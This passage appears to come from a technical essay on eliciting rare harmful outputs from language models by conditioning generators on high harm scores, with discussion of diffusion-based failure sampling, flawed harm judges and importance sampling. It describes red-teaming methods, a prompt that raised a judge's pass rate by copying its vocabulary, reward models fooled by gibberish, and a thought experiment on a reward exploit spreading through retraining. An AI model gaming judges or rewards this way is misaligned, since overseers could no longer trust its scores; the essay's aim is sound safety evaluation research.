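| HalfCheetah, replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The penalty seems to produce most of the improvement when RvS collapses. On the medium HalfCheetah dataset, reweighting alone lowered the score from 16.2 to 4.0, while the penalty alone raised it to 40.7. With both parts, requesting the expert's return scored at least as high as the best of RvS's four results on all three walker datasets.

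A language-model version might take the most harmful 5% of answers, label them with scores above the maximum, and train the model to write those same answers when given those scores. A request for 10 would then produce something like the worst recorded answers instead of nonsense. This would make the tool more dependable, but the requested number would lose its meaning, because a tester who asked for 10 and got a 9 wouldn't learn whether a 10 exists. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether strong generalisation beyond the data is possible at all.

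### Evidence that some extrapolation works

Models sometimes exceed their data. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues requested returns above the highest in the dataset and found that the Decision Transformer was "sometimes capable of extrapolation". Nguyen and colleagues requested five times the highest recorded return in Seaquest and another game, Qbert. With their remedy, a penalty that pulls the model towards recorded behaviour without forcing it to stay there, RvS achieved returns well above the best in the data for both games.

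These datasets were very weak, however, which left plenty of room for improvement. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the same model reached only 19.1 in Qbert and 1.4 in Seaquest. Part of the gain may also come from repeating a familiar action for longer, which often raises an Atari score. If so, harm that adds up in a similar way, such as repeated insults in a reply, would be the most likely kind to extrapolate. A failure that requires knowledge or a strategy missing from all the examples would be much less likely to appear. The games show that a model can go beyond its training data, but they don't show how far a language model could go beyond its worst examples.

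### When a high request selects luck

In a random environment, a high score may be due to chance instead of good choices. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that is easy to adapt to red-teaming. Suppose 1% of an attacker's prompts are of a reliable kind that works 99% of the time, and the other 99% are of a weak kind that works 1% of the time. Each kind then accounts for half of the successful attacks, so an attacker conditioned on success will choose the weak kind half the time and succeed in only 50% of its attempts. The original success rate was 2%, but the reliable prompts alone would achieve 99%. Asking for a different score doesn't help, because the only possible scores are success and failure.

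With more than two scores, the selection can become worse than that. Suppose one prompt always draws a reply that scores 8, while another draws a 9 once in 100 tries and a 0 otherwise. Conditioning on 9 selects only the second prompt, whose average score is 0.09. This is a mistake if the tester wants an attack that works reliably, but not if they are looking for the worst case. They must then send the second prompt many times, since ten tries have a 90% chance of drawing only harmless replies.

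*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) includes a version of Connect Four designed to expose this problem. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the far-right column. The agent can guarantee a win by playing well throughout, or it can try to stack four pieces in that column and win only if the opponent fails to block. The lucky wins are quick, and in the training data they count as wins like any others.

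A threshold can make the problem better or worse, depending on how high it is. Russo considers 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One is reliable and averages 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but vary widely, often landing near 0 or 1. The reliable option passes a threshold of 0.8 about 92% of the time, and a typical volatile one passes about 30% of the time. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one about 6%, so conditioning favours the volatile options. Russo finds that moderately high thresholds improve the average reward, while very high ones reduce it.

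Luck mainly affects attackers, though a judge that gives the same answer different scores would add some too. A tester can reduce the problem by sending each prompt several times and averaging the scores, as Lee and colleagues' attacker does with its log-toxicity. With 20 replies per prompt, a prompt that works 1% of the time will almost never look like one that works 99% of the time. But the average would hide a prompt that draws a severe reply once in 100 tries, so the tester should also record the highest score.

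### How far conditioning on success can move a model

Even with perfect training and no luck, conditioning only changes how often the original model makes each choice. Russo proves exactly how far it goes when the outcome is either success or failure. Let π₀ be the original policy, and let Q(s, a) be the probability that a run succeeds after action a in state s, if π₀ makes all the later choices. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that π₀ takes in that state. The *action-influence* measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success:

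I(s) = [standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s)]²

The theorem states that the success-conditioned policy is an exact solution to this problem:

maximise Σₛ d(s) × [average of Q(s, a) under π − V(s)]

subject to Σₛ d⁺(s) × χ²(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σₛ d⁺(s) × I(s)

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under π₀, and d⁺(s) is the expected number among successful runs only. The χ² divergence is the average, over π₀'s actions, of (π(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − 1)². It is largest when π makes a previously rare action common. To a first approximation, conditioning therefore finds the greatest improvement possible within a limited distance of the original policy, and the original policy's behaviour sets that limit.

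Russo also proves that, in every state, the relative gain in the chance of success from changing that one choice equals both the χ² distance from the original policy and the action-influence. In his example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the original policy picks each equally often. The action-influence is only 0.0001, so conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better option would raise it to 50.5%.

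The distance is limited, but it can still be large. In the earlier two-token example, the common first token leads to a score of 9 in 0.1% of cases, while the rare one leads to it in 10%. If "success" means scoring 9, the action-influence is about 24.5. Conditioning only the first token therefore adds about 24.5 times the original chance of a 9, raising it from 0.2% to about 5.1%. Conditioning the later tokens as well raises it to 100%. The method can change a model drastically when a few choices decide whether the answer is harmful, but it does little when the outcome hardly depends on the choice.

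For rare actions, this limit is stricter than the one in standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If an action has a base probability of one in a million, a fixed χ² limit of 1 allows a new probability of about 0.1%, while the same limit on the KL divergence from the original policy allows about 9.5%. Under conditioning, however, the limit grows with the action-influence instead of staying fixed, and the action-influence is large if the rare action is what leads to harm.

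Testers can use the equality to check whether conditioning has any effect. They can compare the model's next-token predictions on known harmful answers with and without the request, then calculate the χ² distance, without generating or grading new answers. If the distance is close to zero for an exactly conditioned model, no single choice of token changes the chance of harm much. For a trained model, a value near zero could also mean that it never learned to use the request.

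Russo's theorem describes exact conditioning, but he also gives a bound for trained models. For text with a consistent judge, exact conditioning always produces the requested outcome, so the bound becomes

elicited failure rate ≥ 1 − √(Δ/2)

where Δ is the extra loss of the trained model on a harmful answer, compared with exact conditioning. If Δ is 0.02 for the whole answer, at least 90% of the outputs will be harmful. If it is 0.02 for each of 100 tokens, Δ is 2 and the bound falls to zero. The loss has to come from harmful answers that the original model produced. For a score missing from the data, the tester has no such answers, so the bound offers no assurance about the request.

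## Can repeated sampling and retraining extend the range?

Repeated sampling and retraining can extend the range in simulators. The model has to guess what would earn a score beyond its training data, but testers can check the guess. They generate samples at the requested score, measure their actual scores, add the results to the data and retrain. If even a few samples are worse than anything seen before, the next round starts from a wider range. Engineers already test vehicles and other controlled machines this way, conditioning explicitly on a measured score.

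That score is *robustness*, which measures how far a simulated run stayed from failure. For two vehicles, it can be the smallest distance between them during the run, with zero meaning a collision. Unlike a harm score, robustness is lower for worse outcomes, so a tester who wants failures requests a low value.

### How the diffusion-based failure sampler works

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, introduced a method called DiFS. A simulator runs the system under a sequence of disturbances x, such as sensor errors, and p(x) states how likely each sequence is. If f(x) is the resulting run and ρ its robustness, the goal is to sample from

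p*(x | r_fail) ∝ 1[ρ(f(x)) ≤ r_fail] × p(x)

The bracket equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. This is again exact conditioning, applied to disturbances instead of answers, so failures that were more probable than others before conditioning are still more probable after it.

The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into data by removing the noise in many small steps. In DiFS, each step also receives the requested robustness. Training goes as follows:

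1. Draw 10,000 disturbance sequences from p(x), simulate them and record the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold at the median robustness, and train the model on all the sequences with their measured values.
3. Generate 10,000 new sequences, requesting for each a robustness chosen at random between the failure level and the threshold.
4. Simulate them, record the robustness they achieved, lower the threshold to the new median and add the sequences to the stored data.
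5. Retrain on all stored sequences at or below the threshold and go back to step 3. Stop once the threshold reaches the failure level, which means that at least half of the new sequences cause failures.

The simplest test problem shows how this can reach robustness values outside the data. A disturbance is a pair of numbers, x₀ and x₁, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and robustness is 3 minus the smaller of |x₀| and x₁. Failures therefore lie in two separate corners, with a combined probability of about 3.6 in a million. The first 10,000 samples have a 96% chance of containing no failures, and their lowest robustness will typically be about 0.5. The first threshold is 3, so roughly a sixth of the next requests are for lower robustness than any in the data. Many of the samples generated for those requests will miss the target, but relabelling keeps them usable, as it does for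 text.

If the program only kept the better half of its samples each round and drew more like them, it would need about 18 rounds to reach an event this rare. DiFS took about four because it can condition directly on the low end of the range.

### Results on five systems

The other four systems are a pendulum that a controller holds upright, a car crossing an intersection, a lunar lander aiming for its pad, and an F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system. The disturbances are random torques for the pendulum and errors in the controller's observations for the other three. A single F-16 run involves 1,200 disturbance values.

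Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with two older methods. The first, the cross-entropy method, draws samples from a distribution in a simple family, refits the distribution to the samples closest to failure, and repeats. It uses scores to choose samples but does not take a requested score as input. Delecki and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions) as the distribution. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) names the rarity of failures as a major challenge for the method, but it can still beat plain sampling. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), it produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous driving scenarios. The second method, adaptive stress testing, trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose disturbances that cause a failure.

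To judge the results, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 real failures of each system by brute-force simulation. For the lander this took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. They then drew a neighbourhood around each real failure, extending to the fifth-nearest other real failure. *Coverage* is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure, so a sampler that repeats a single failure scores near zero. *Density* is higher when more of the generated failures fall where real ones are common. The table gives coverage first, then the share of generated samples that failed. Its base probabilities come from the paper's first version, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024).

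| System | Base failure probability | DiFS | Cross-entropy method | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number problem | 1 in 290,000 | 0.98 / 90% | 0.26 / 18% | 0.11 / 87% |
| Pendulum | 1 in 4,800 | 0.90 / 80% | 0.47 / 60% | 0.12 / 34% |
| Intersection | 1 in 5,000 | 0.88 / 57% | 0.06 / 88% | 0.05 / 85% |
| Lunar lander | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.88 / 67% | no failures | 0.03 / 91% |
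| F-16 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 / 69% | 0.34 / 42% | 0.002 / 41% |

DiFS had the best coverage and density on every system, but not always the highest failure rate. On the lander, the reinforcement learning agent produced failures more often but kept finding almost the same crash, much as Perez and colleagues' attacker kept reusing one word.

The lander is the best evidence that the loop extends the range. DiFS used 100,000 simulations, and the same number of ordinary runs would have only about a 5% chance of including any failures. For the pendulum, the intersection and the F-16, the first batch alone should contain one or two failures, so those results mostly show that the model can learn from very few examples. The high coverage also comes from fairly simple sets of failures. Apart from the two-number problem, Delecki and colleagues could identify distinct groups of disturbances only for the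 pendulum and the lander, which had two each.

Conditioning made the search faster, but the loop also reached the failures without it. The only test of this, on the two-number problem, removed the robustness input and ran the loop again. Without that input, the loop needed eight rounds instead of four, and the failure rate fell from 90% to 83%. Coverage fell from 0.84 to 0.80, which is within the variation between runs. The main results give a coverage of 0.98, not 0.84, for the same conditioned model.

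### Four scenarios at an intersection

DiFS assumes that every run starts from the same situation. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) also gave the model the starting positions and speeds of two vehicles. The car under test enters an intersection from the south and misjudges the other vehicle's position and speed. The other vehicle can come from any of four directions, each treated as a separate scenario. The researchers trained on samples with the lowest tenth of robustness values instead of the lowest half. For comparison, they collected real failures from three weeks of ordinary simulation on a computer cluster.

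| Other vehicle comes from | Base failure probability | Failure rate, diffusion model | Failure rate, cross-entropy method | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 688,000 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

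The cross-entropy method found no failures in the south scenario, where collisions are rarest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method's Gaussian shape, which fits badly when failures are scattered with no prominent cluster. The diffusion model made collisions about 147,000 times as common as they were under ordinary noise.

In the north scenario, the method made collisions only about six times as common. Although every final request was for a robustness of zero, more than 98% of the samples in three of the four scenarios avoided a collision. Luck may be part of the reason, because the other vehicle behaved randomly, just as some attackers' targets reply at random.

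The coverage figures also show that the model missed failures. In the west scenario, more than half of the neighbourhoods around real failures contained no generated failure, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that coverage was high in all scenarios. In the south scenario, the missing cases involved unusual sideways movement, which Wang and colleagues trace to abnormal steering after the collision. They could identify these gaps only because they had run 707 million ordinary simulations of that scenario.

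In a follow-up study, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) explain why each scenario has its own model. They first tried one model for all four. Failures from the north, which are about 520 times as common as failures from the south, soon dominated the training data, so the model missed failures from the other directions. A red-team tester who pools all kinds of harm under one score could miss the rare kinds in the same way.

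The follow-up also compressed each 1,000-step model into a one-step version, which cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.3 seconds. The failure rate rose and coverage fell in all four scenarios. In the north, the failure rate went from 0.5% to 2.3% while coverage dropped from 0.90 to 0.20.

### Failures that no gradual path leads to

The loop depends on near-failures leading to failures. *Subset simulation*, an older engineering method, depends on the same thing. It keeps the samples closest to failure, explores around them and repeats this at successive levels, each with a stricter threshold. This can work well even for very rare events. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), one run targeted an event with a probability of about one in eight billion, and the number of failures among 3,000 samples rose from 3 to 6, 59 and then 582 over the last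 four levels.

Repeated sampling can also lead away from the most likely failure. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives an example with two independent disturbances, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5, so the first kind of failure is about 110 times as likely. But robustness barely changes as the first disturbance grows to 3.5, then drops suddenly. Robustness falls quickly as the second disturbance grows to 2, then more slowly. The early rounds therefore favour samples with a large second disturbance and discard those heading towards the likelier failure.

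*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) ran this example 10,000 times with 500 samples per level, and its estimates of the failure probability were typically wrong by a factor of about 80. The search does reach failures, so the error is not apparent from its output. Scoring the same runs by their distance from the two limits, 4 and 5, would direct the search towards the more likely failure, even though the same runs would count as failures. A judge can therefore classify every harmful answer correctly and still misdirect the search through the scores it gives to harmless ones.

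A run can also miss a failure by chance. In another of Breitung's examples, the system has four equally likely failure regions. Only nine of 50 runs found all four, and one run found a single region.

Kanjilal and Bect's remedy divides the disturbances by direction and keeps samples in every division, which reduced the typical error to a factor of about 3. But with a different dividing line, both failure regions were reachable from the same half, and the error stayed at a factor of about 76. The remedy works if the tester already has some idea of where the failures are.

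Nothing in DiFS removes this weakness, and none of its five test systems was built to expose it. A text equivalent would be a medical answer with one wrong digit in a dose. The same answer with the correct digit is harmless, so no series of gradually worse answers leads to the mistake. The loop could find it only by chance, and retraining on other failures may well lower that chance.

### What carries over to language models

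Repeated sampling and retraining needs only a generator and a score. Quark already samples, scores and retrains, but it conditions generation on the mild end of the scale each round, while DiFS conditions on the severe end.

The closest red-teaming equivalent of DiFS is an attacker that writes prompts. In the simulator, the diffusion model generates disturbances while the car under test stays the same, so every reported crash is a crash of the original system. A tester can likewise send each generated prompt to the unmodified target. If the loop instead retrains a copy of the target to write worse answers, those answers come from the copy rather than the original. DiFS doesn't weight its later samples by their original probability. A text version that did the same could drift towards answers the target would almost never give, so the tester would have to calculate each answer's probability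 under the original model.

A tester who has the target's token probabilities can do that calculation for a fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the ratio between the target's probabilities and those of a second model to correct for harmful answers that the second model over-produces. There is no formula for how likely users are to send a given prompt. The simulators have a formula for the probability of their disturbances, but it is partly assumed. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of sensor noise to get a reasonable failure rate, so even their base probabilities don't describe a real car.

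The bigger difference is the score. Distance is exact, takes little compute, and usually changes only slightly when the disturbance does, while harm scores often don't change so gradually. In the running example, 98.9% of answers score 0, so the median is 0 and a rule that keeps the worse half can't separate a promising answer from an ordinary one. All the progress would have to come from the requests, and if the first batch contained only zeros, the model would have no examples to teach it what a higher score means.

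*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) ranks a language model's outputs by how close they come to a rare event, so that sampling can advance through intermediate levels. The ideal ranking would use the probability that the event eventually occurs, but this is as hard to calculate as the look-ahead value in tilted sampling, so the method uses an imperfect substitute.

Staged sampling can also work without retraining the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shifts computation towards informative partial answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a method related to subset simulation to the model's internal activations. Since neither method involves retraining, the judge's mistakes can misdirect a search but don't become training data, whereas in a DiFS-style loop they would in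 every round.

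## What does a high score select when the score is flawed?

A high score selects two kinds of output: those that are harmful, and those that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. When real failures are rare, the mistakes can easily outnumber them. Suppose one output in 10,000 is truly harmful, and the judge gives its top score to 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. A million outputs then include 100 harmful ones, of which 90 get the top score. About 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs get it too, so

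share of top-scored outputs that are harmful ≈ 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

This judge is right about 99.9% of all outputs. Yet when a tester conditions on its top score, the judge counts every elicited output as a failure, while only 8% really are. Conditioning still helps, because harmful outputs become about 800 times as common as in ordinary sampling. But the true rate can't exceed 8% with this judge, however well the model learns to follow the request. A judge that works well on common failures can still be unreliable on rare ones. If one output in 100 were harmful, 90% of this judge's top scores would be correct.

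Graded scores have the same problem. If a score is the sum of true harm and random error, choosing high scores favours outputs with large upward errors as well as harmful ones. If harm and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, half of a score's distance from the mean is error on average, so the highest scores tend to contain the largest errors. Only errors that change the ranking matter, since adding two points to every score leaves the selection unchanged.

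*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example with five possible outputs. The scorer overrates the two rarest, which together make up 4% of ordinary samples. The table shows how these numbers change under tilted sampling and exact conditioning.

| Sampling | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Tilted, β = 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
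| Tilted, β = 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Conditioned on the top score | 1.00 | 0.10 |

If both columns measured harm, a tester who requested the maximum would get output that was less harmful than usual, and the score wouldn't reveal it. Wahi chose the numbers as an illustration, so they don't show how often this happens. But he also describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's task was to find defects, and its precision at that didn't change.

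### How often harm judges are wrong

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found 48 harmful ones. The table compares four of the judges with those labels.

| Judge | Harmful responses found, out of 48 | Harmless responses flagged | Share of flagged responses that were harmful |
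|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% |

Almost 5% of these responses were harmful, which makes the judges' task fairly easy. The HarmBench classifier had the fewest false alarms but still flagged 0.6% of the harmless responses, six times the rate in the worked example. If its error rates stayed the same and a failure occurred once in 10,000 outputs, less than 1% of its flags would be correct.

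Some of the errors are easy to exploit. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that human annotators hadn't labeled harmful, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A model conditioned on this classifier's score might learn to write refusals that mention weapons.

Counting only top scores also misses real harm. One judge rated the responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, close to the rate from human labels, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. All of these comparisons depend on one person's labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point rather than the truth.

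*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on outputs that had already scored high. The researchers attacked four open models, kept the outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful, and collected about 6,600 human labels. Only about 22% of the flagged outputs were harmful, if the paper's counts are right. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs but reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, because the paper also states that the number of outputs falls at each step from level 1 (harmless) to level 5, which would be impossible if 78% were at the three harmful levels.

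The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced selection of these outputs, and on average the judges did little better than chance. The first judge had already removed the easy cases, so this doesn't show that the other judges fail on ordinary text. But conditioning on a high score removes the easy cases in the same way. For one target, a form of best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

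### A model trained to raise a toxicity score

*Reverse Constitutional AI* shows how training a model to raise a harm score can degrade its output. In Constitutional AI, a model revises its answers to follow written principles. The reverse method does the same with principles that describe harm. Llama3-8B revised its answers to 30,000 prompts over four rounds. Llama3-70B ranked the versions by toxicity and coherence, and a reward model learned to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained Llama3-8B to increase its reward.

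During the revisions, coherence rose from 2.10 after the first round to 3.05 after the third, on a scale from 1 to 5, then fell in the fourth as the model added toxic keywords at the expense of logic. Reinforcement learning led to a similar problem, as the model kept returning to a few themes that the reward model scored highly. In one case, it answered a request about one crime with repetitive text about an unrelated one.

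The researchers' remedy, *probability clamping*, changes how the reward model learns. For each pair of answers, the reward model estimates the probability that the higher-ranked one is better:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the higher-ranked and lower-ranked answers. The usual loss is −log P, which always falls as the gap between the rewards grows. In pilot runs without clamping, P soon exceeded 0.95, which means a gap of more than 2.9 points. Clamping replaces any P below 0.4 with 0.4 and any P above 0.6 with 0.6 before computing the loss. Once the gap reaches 0.41 points, widening it brings no further benefit, so a few toxic words can't easily gain a huge lead over everything else.

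| | Without clamping | With clamping |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, from 1 to 5 | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| Diversity | 3.83 | 5.46 |
| Combined score (70% toxicity, 30% coherence) | 2.81 | 3.00 |

The combined scores imply average toxicity of about 2.8 without clamping and 2.9 with it, so coherence improved without lowering toxicity. The diversity figures are harder to interpret, because the paper's definition would keep them at roughly 1 or below.

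The reason for the improvement is uncertain. The researchers argue that clamping stops the training signal from vanishing, but by their formula the clamped loss is flat outside the interval, so there is no signal there, even for pairs that the reward model ranks badly wrong. A simpler explanation is that clamping keeps the rewards close together, which weakens the training pressure toward the highest ones. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model might work as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

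Clamping also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly prefers one answer, the reward model still learns that preference, only with a smaller gap. The evaluation would probably miss such a mistake, because the same Llama3-70B model ranked the training answers and scored the results. The researchers report that a small human check agreed with the scores, but give no figures. This case is milder than Wahi's example, because coherence was higher than in the original model even without clamping.

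### Successes credited to the wrong goal

A judge can also detect real misbehaviour but count it towards the wrong test. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, using a system that trains an attacker model against financial-services guardrails (filters that block forbidden requests and replies). The judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, decided whether each reply broke the particular policy being tested.

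The researchers looked for attacks that the judge had scored as successful even though its own explanation suggested a different problem, and found 274. One researcher reviewed every case and concluded that the attacker had not achieved the goal in any of them. In training, the attacker would have earned a reward each time for something the testers weren't looking for. Because the researchers picked these cases for signs of error, the number doesn't show how common the mistake is.

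A second judge, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes (81.4%). On a broader set of recorded replies, it also rejected about a third of those that Opus had counted as successes. That set has no human labels, so nobody can tell how many of those rejections were correct. A third model, Laya, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of replies before training on Opus's judgements and 92.3% afterwards. But Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes too, so its high agreement doesn't make it a good check on Opus.

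The system has other safeguards against false rewards. If the target returns an empty reply or the program can't read the judge's answer, the attempt earns no credit and the attacker doesn't learn from it. If a test requires the input to contain a particular piece of personal data, the program checks that it does. Liu, Kemik and colleagues didn't measure how replacing the judge would affect training.

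### Requesting the model's own training reward

The conditioning value can also be the model's training reward. A request for a high value should then produce good answers, along with anything the reward wrongly favours, such as padding or flattery. This is a defect in ordinary use but helps someone auditing the reward. The auditor can request a high reward, have someone rate the answers independently, and read those with the largest gap:

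gap = training reward − independent rating

The reward and the rater's score must be on the same scale, and the rater must not share the reward's faults. Even then, the search covers only reward errors that the model's own writing is likely to trigger. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a leading reward model can score gibberish above good reference answers. Exact conditioning would almost never produce such text, because an ordinary language model almost never writes it.

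Contributors to an online forum debated in 2022 and 2023 whether this makes conditioning safer than reinforcement learning. They considered a model that keeps learning from its own past runs, with a program that always requests a reward in the top 5% of those seen so far. Suppose the model has 10,000 stored runs and, by chance, one of them used an exploit that earned far more than any other run. The top 5% contains that run and 499 ordinary ones. A model that used the exploit every time would predict those 499 badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely. The defender of conditioning concluded that new behaviour would spread gradually and give people time to intervene.

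The critic replied that one example could be enough. If rewards had always been around 100 and a run then earned 10,000, a capable model would infer that much higher rewards were possible. It might then raise its estimate of a top-5% reward sharply and change its behaviour accordingly. The defender answered that the program, not the model, calculates the threshold from the stored runs. If the ordinary rewards average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the 95th percentile is about 125, and one outlier hardly changes it. The model is also trained to imitate runs that earned the requested reward, rather than to find the best way of earning it.

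The defender is right about exact conditioning, but "gradually" may still mean quickly. Suppose each round of training replaces all 10,000 runs with new ones, and the model imitates the top 5% perfectly.

| Round after the discovery | Chance that a run uses the exploit | Expected exploits in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2% | 20 |
| Second | 4% | 400 |
| Third | 80% | 8,000 |
| Fourth | 100% | 10,000 |

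The exploit becomes 20 times as common each round until it dominates the top 5%. In the first round, people would be warned only if they noticed 20 strange runs among 10,000. If the program always requested the highest reward seen so far, as a red-team tester does when requesting the maximum, the exploit would be the only matching example from the start.

These arguments are about an idealised learner, and neither side tested them. The critic's strongest point is that real networks generalise in ways the idealised learner doesn't. Only an experiment could show how much this matters, such as planting a single exploit in the stored runs, retraining the model and counting how often the exploit reappears.

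Wahi's calculations suggest that neither approach is always safer. To represent prompting, he also considered a method that can move only a limited way from ordinary behaviour. With a scorer that overrated rare outputs, this method ended with a true quality of 0.60, compared with 0.31 for ordinary behaviour. With one that overrated the most common output, it ended at 0.04. Staying close to ordinary behaviour therefore protects against errors on rare outputs but not on common ones.

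He also gives a general limit on how much the average gap between score and true quality can change:

change in gap ≤ M × √(KL/2)

M is the width of the range of possible errors, and KL is the divergence from the original model. Conditioning on an event with probability p gives a divergence of log(1/p), so for any event rarer than about one in seven, the bound is larger than M. The change can't exceed M anyway, so the bound is no help when the request is for a rare failure.

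### Second judges and human checks

A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In the worked example, 8% of the top-scored outputs were harmful, and the second judge is now assumed to flag 90% of those. The table shows results for different shares of the first judge's false alarms that the second judge also flags.

| False alarms the second judge accepts | Share of remaining outputs that are harmful |
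|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 19% (about the same as Jev) | 30% |
| 50% | 14% |

Real judges share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. For some harmful requests, nearly all the judges agreed with each other but not with the human labels. Requiring agreement can also discard most of the failures. Wan and colleagues' eight judges all agreed on 928 responses and disagreed on 112, but 39 of the 48 harmful responses were among the 112. A rule that counted only unanimous verdicts would have found at most nine harmful responses.

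People should therefore read some of the top-scored outputs. If 8% are harmful and the samples are independent, a tester has to read about 35 for a 95% chance of seeing a real failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful request, not just the first. It also multiplies the reported success rate by the share of flagged outputs that people confirm, which would reduce the example's rate from 100% to 8%.

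Human reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer misjudges 5% of real failures and 5% of other outputs, more than a third of the failures they confirm in the example will be false. Some claims are also hard to check. Wan and colleagues note that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Reviewers should also read a random sample of lower-scored outputs, because harm that the judge underrates won't appear among the top scores.

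### Pessimistic scoring

*Pessimistic scoring* lowers an output's score when the scorer is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the formula

adjusted score = r − λu

where r is the original score, u measures how unusual the answer is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To calculate u, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so its error serves as u.

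They tested this on reasoning problems by drawing 512 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Selection rule | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult and varied tasks, the original score was so misleading that ignoring it worked best. Yu and colleagues expect the method to also work on safety tasks but haven't tested it on them.

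In red-teaming, the penalty could hide the failures that testers most want to find, because a rare failure may also be unusual text. Suppose a severe answer scores 9 with a penalty of 6, while a mildly rude one scores 5 with a penalty of 1. The adjusted scores are 3 and 4, so the rude answer ranks higher. A tester could instead keep the score and penalty separate and send high-scoring, unusual outputs to a human reviewer. These would include many of the judge's errors, but could also include severe failures that ranking by adjusted score would have missed.

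## What does an elicited failure rate say about failures in ordinary use?

A tester can learn almost nothing about failures in ordinary use from an elicited failure rate alone. Exact conditioning on harm gives a rate of 100% whether the model ordinarily fails on a prompt once in 1,000 samples or once in a million. This is because conditioning divides each harmful answer's probability by p(s | x), the base probability of getting the requested score, which is the failure rate the tester wants to know.

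### Correcting for the conditioning

A tester can recover the base rate by keeping track of how much the conditioning changed the probability of each output. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge finds output y harmful and 0 otherwise. Let p be the base distribution and q the distribution the tester actually sampled from. Then

P(failure) = Σ p(y | x) × h(y)

= Σ q(y | x) × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] × h(y)

= average, over samples from q, of h(y) × p(y | x) / q(y | x)

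The second line only multiplies and divides by q, so the result is exact as long as q can produce every harmful output that p can. This method is *importance sampling*, and the ratio p/q is the output's weight. In practice, the tester draws k outputs from q, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by k.

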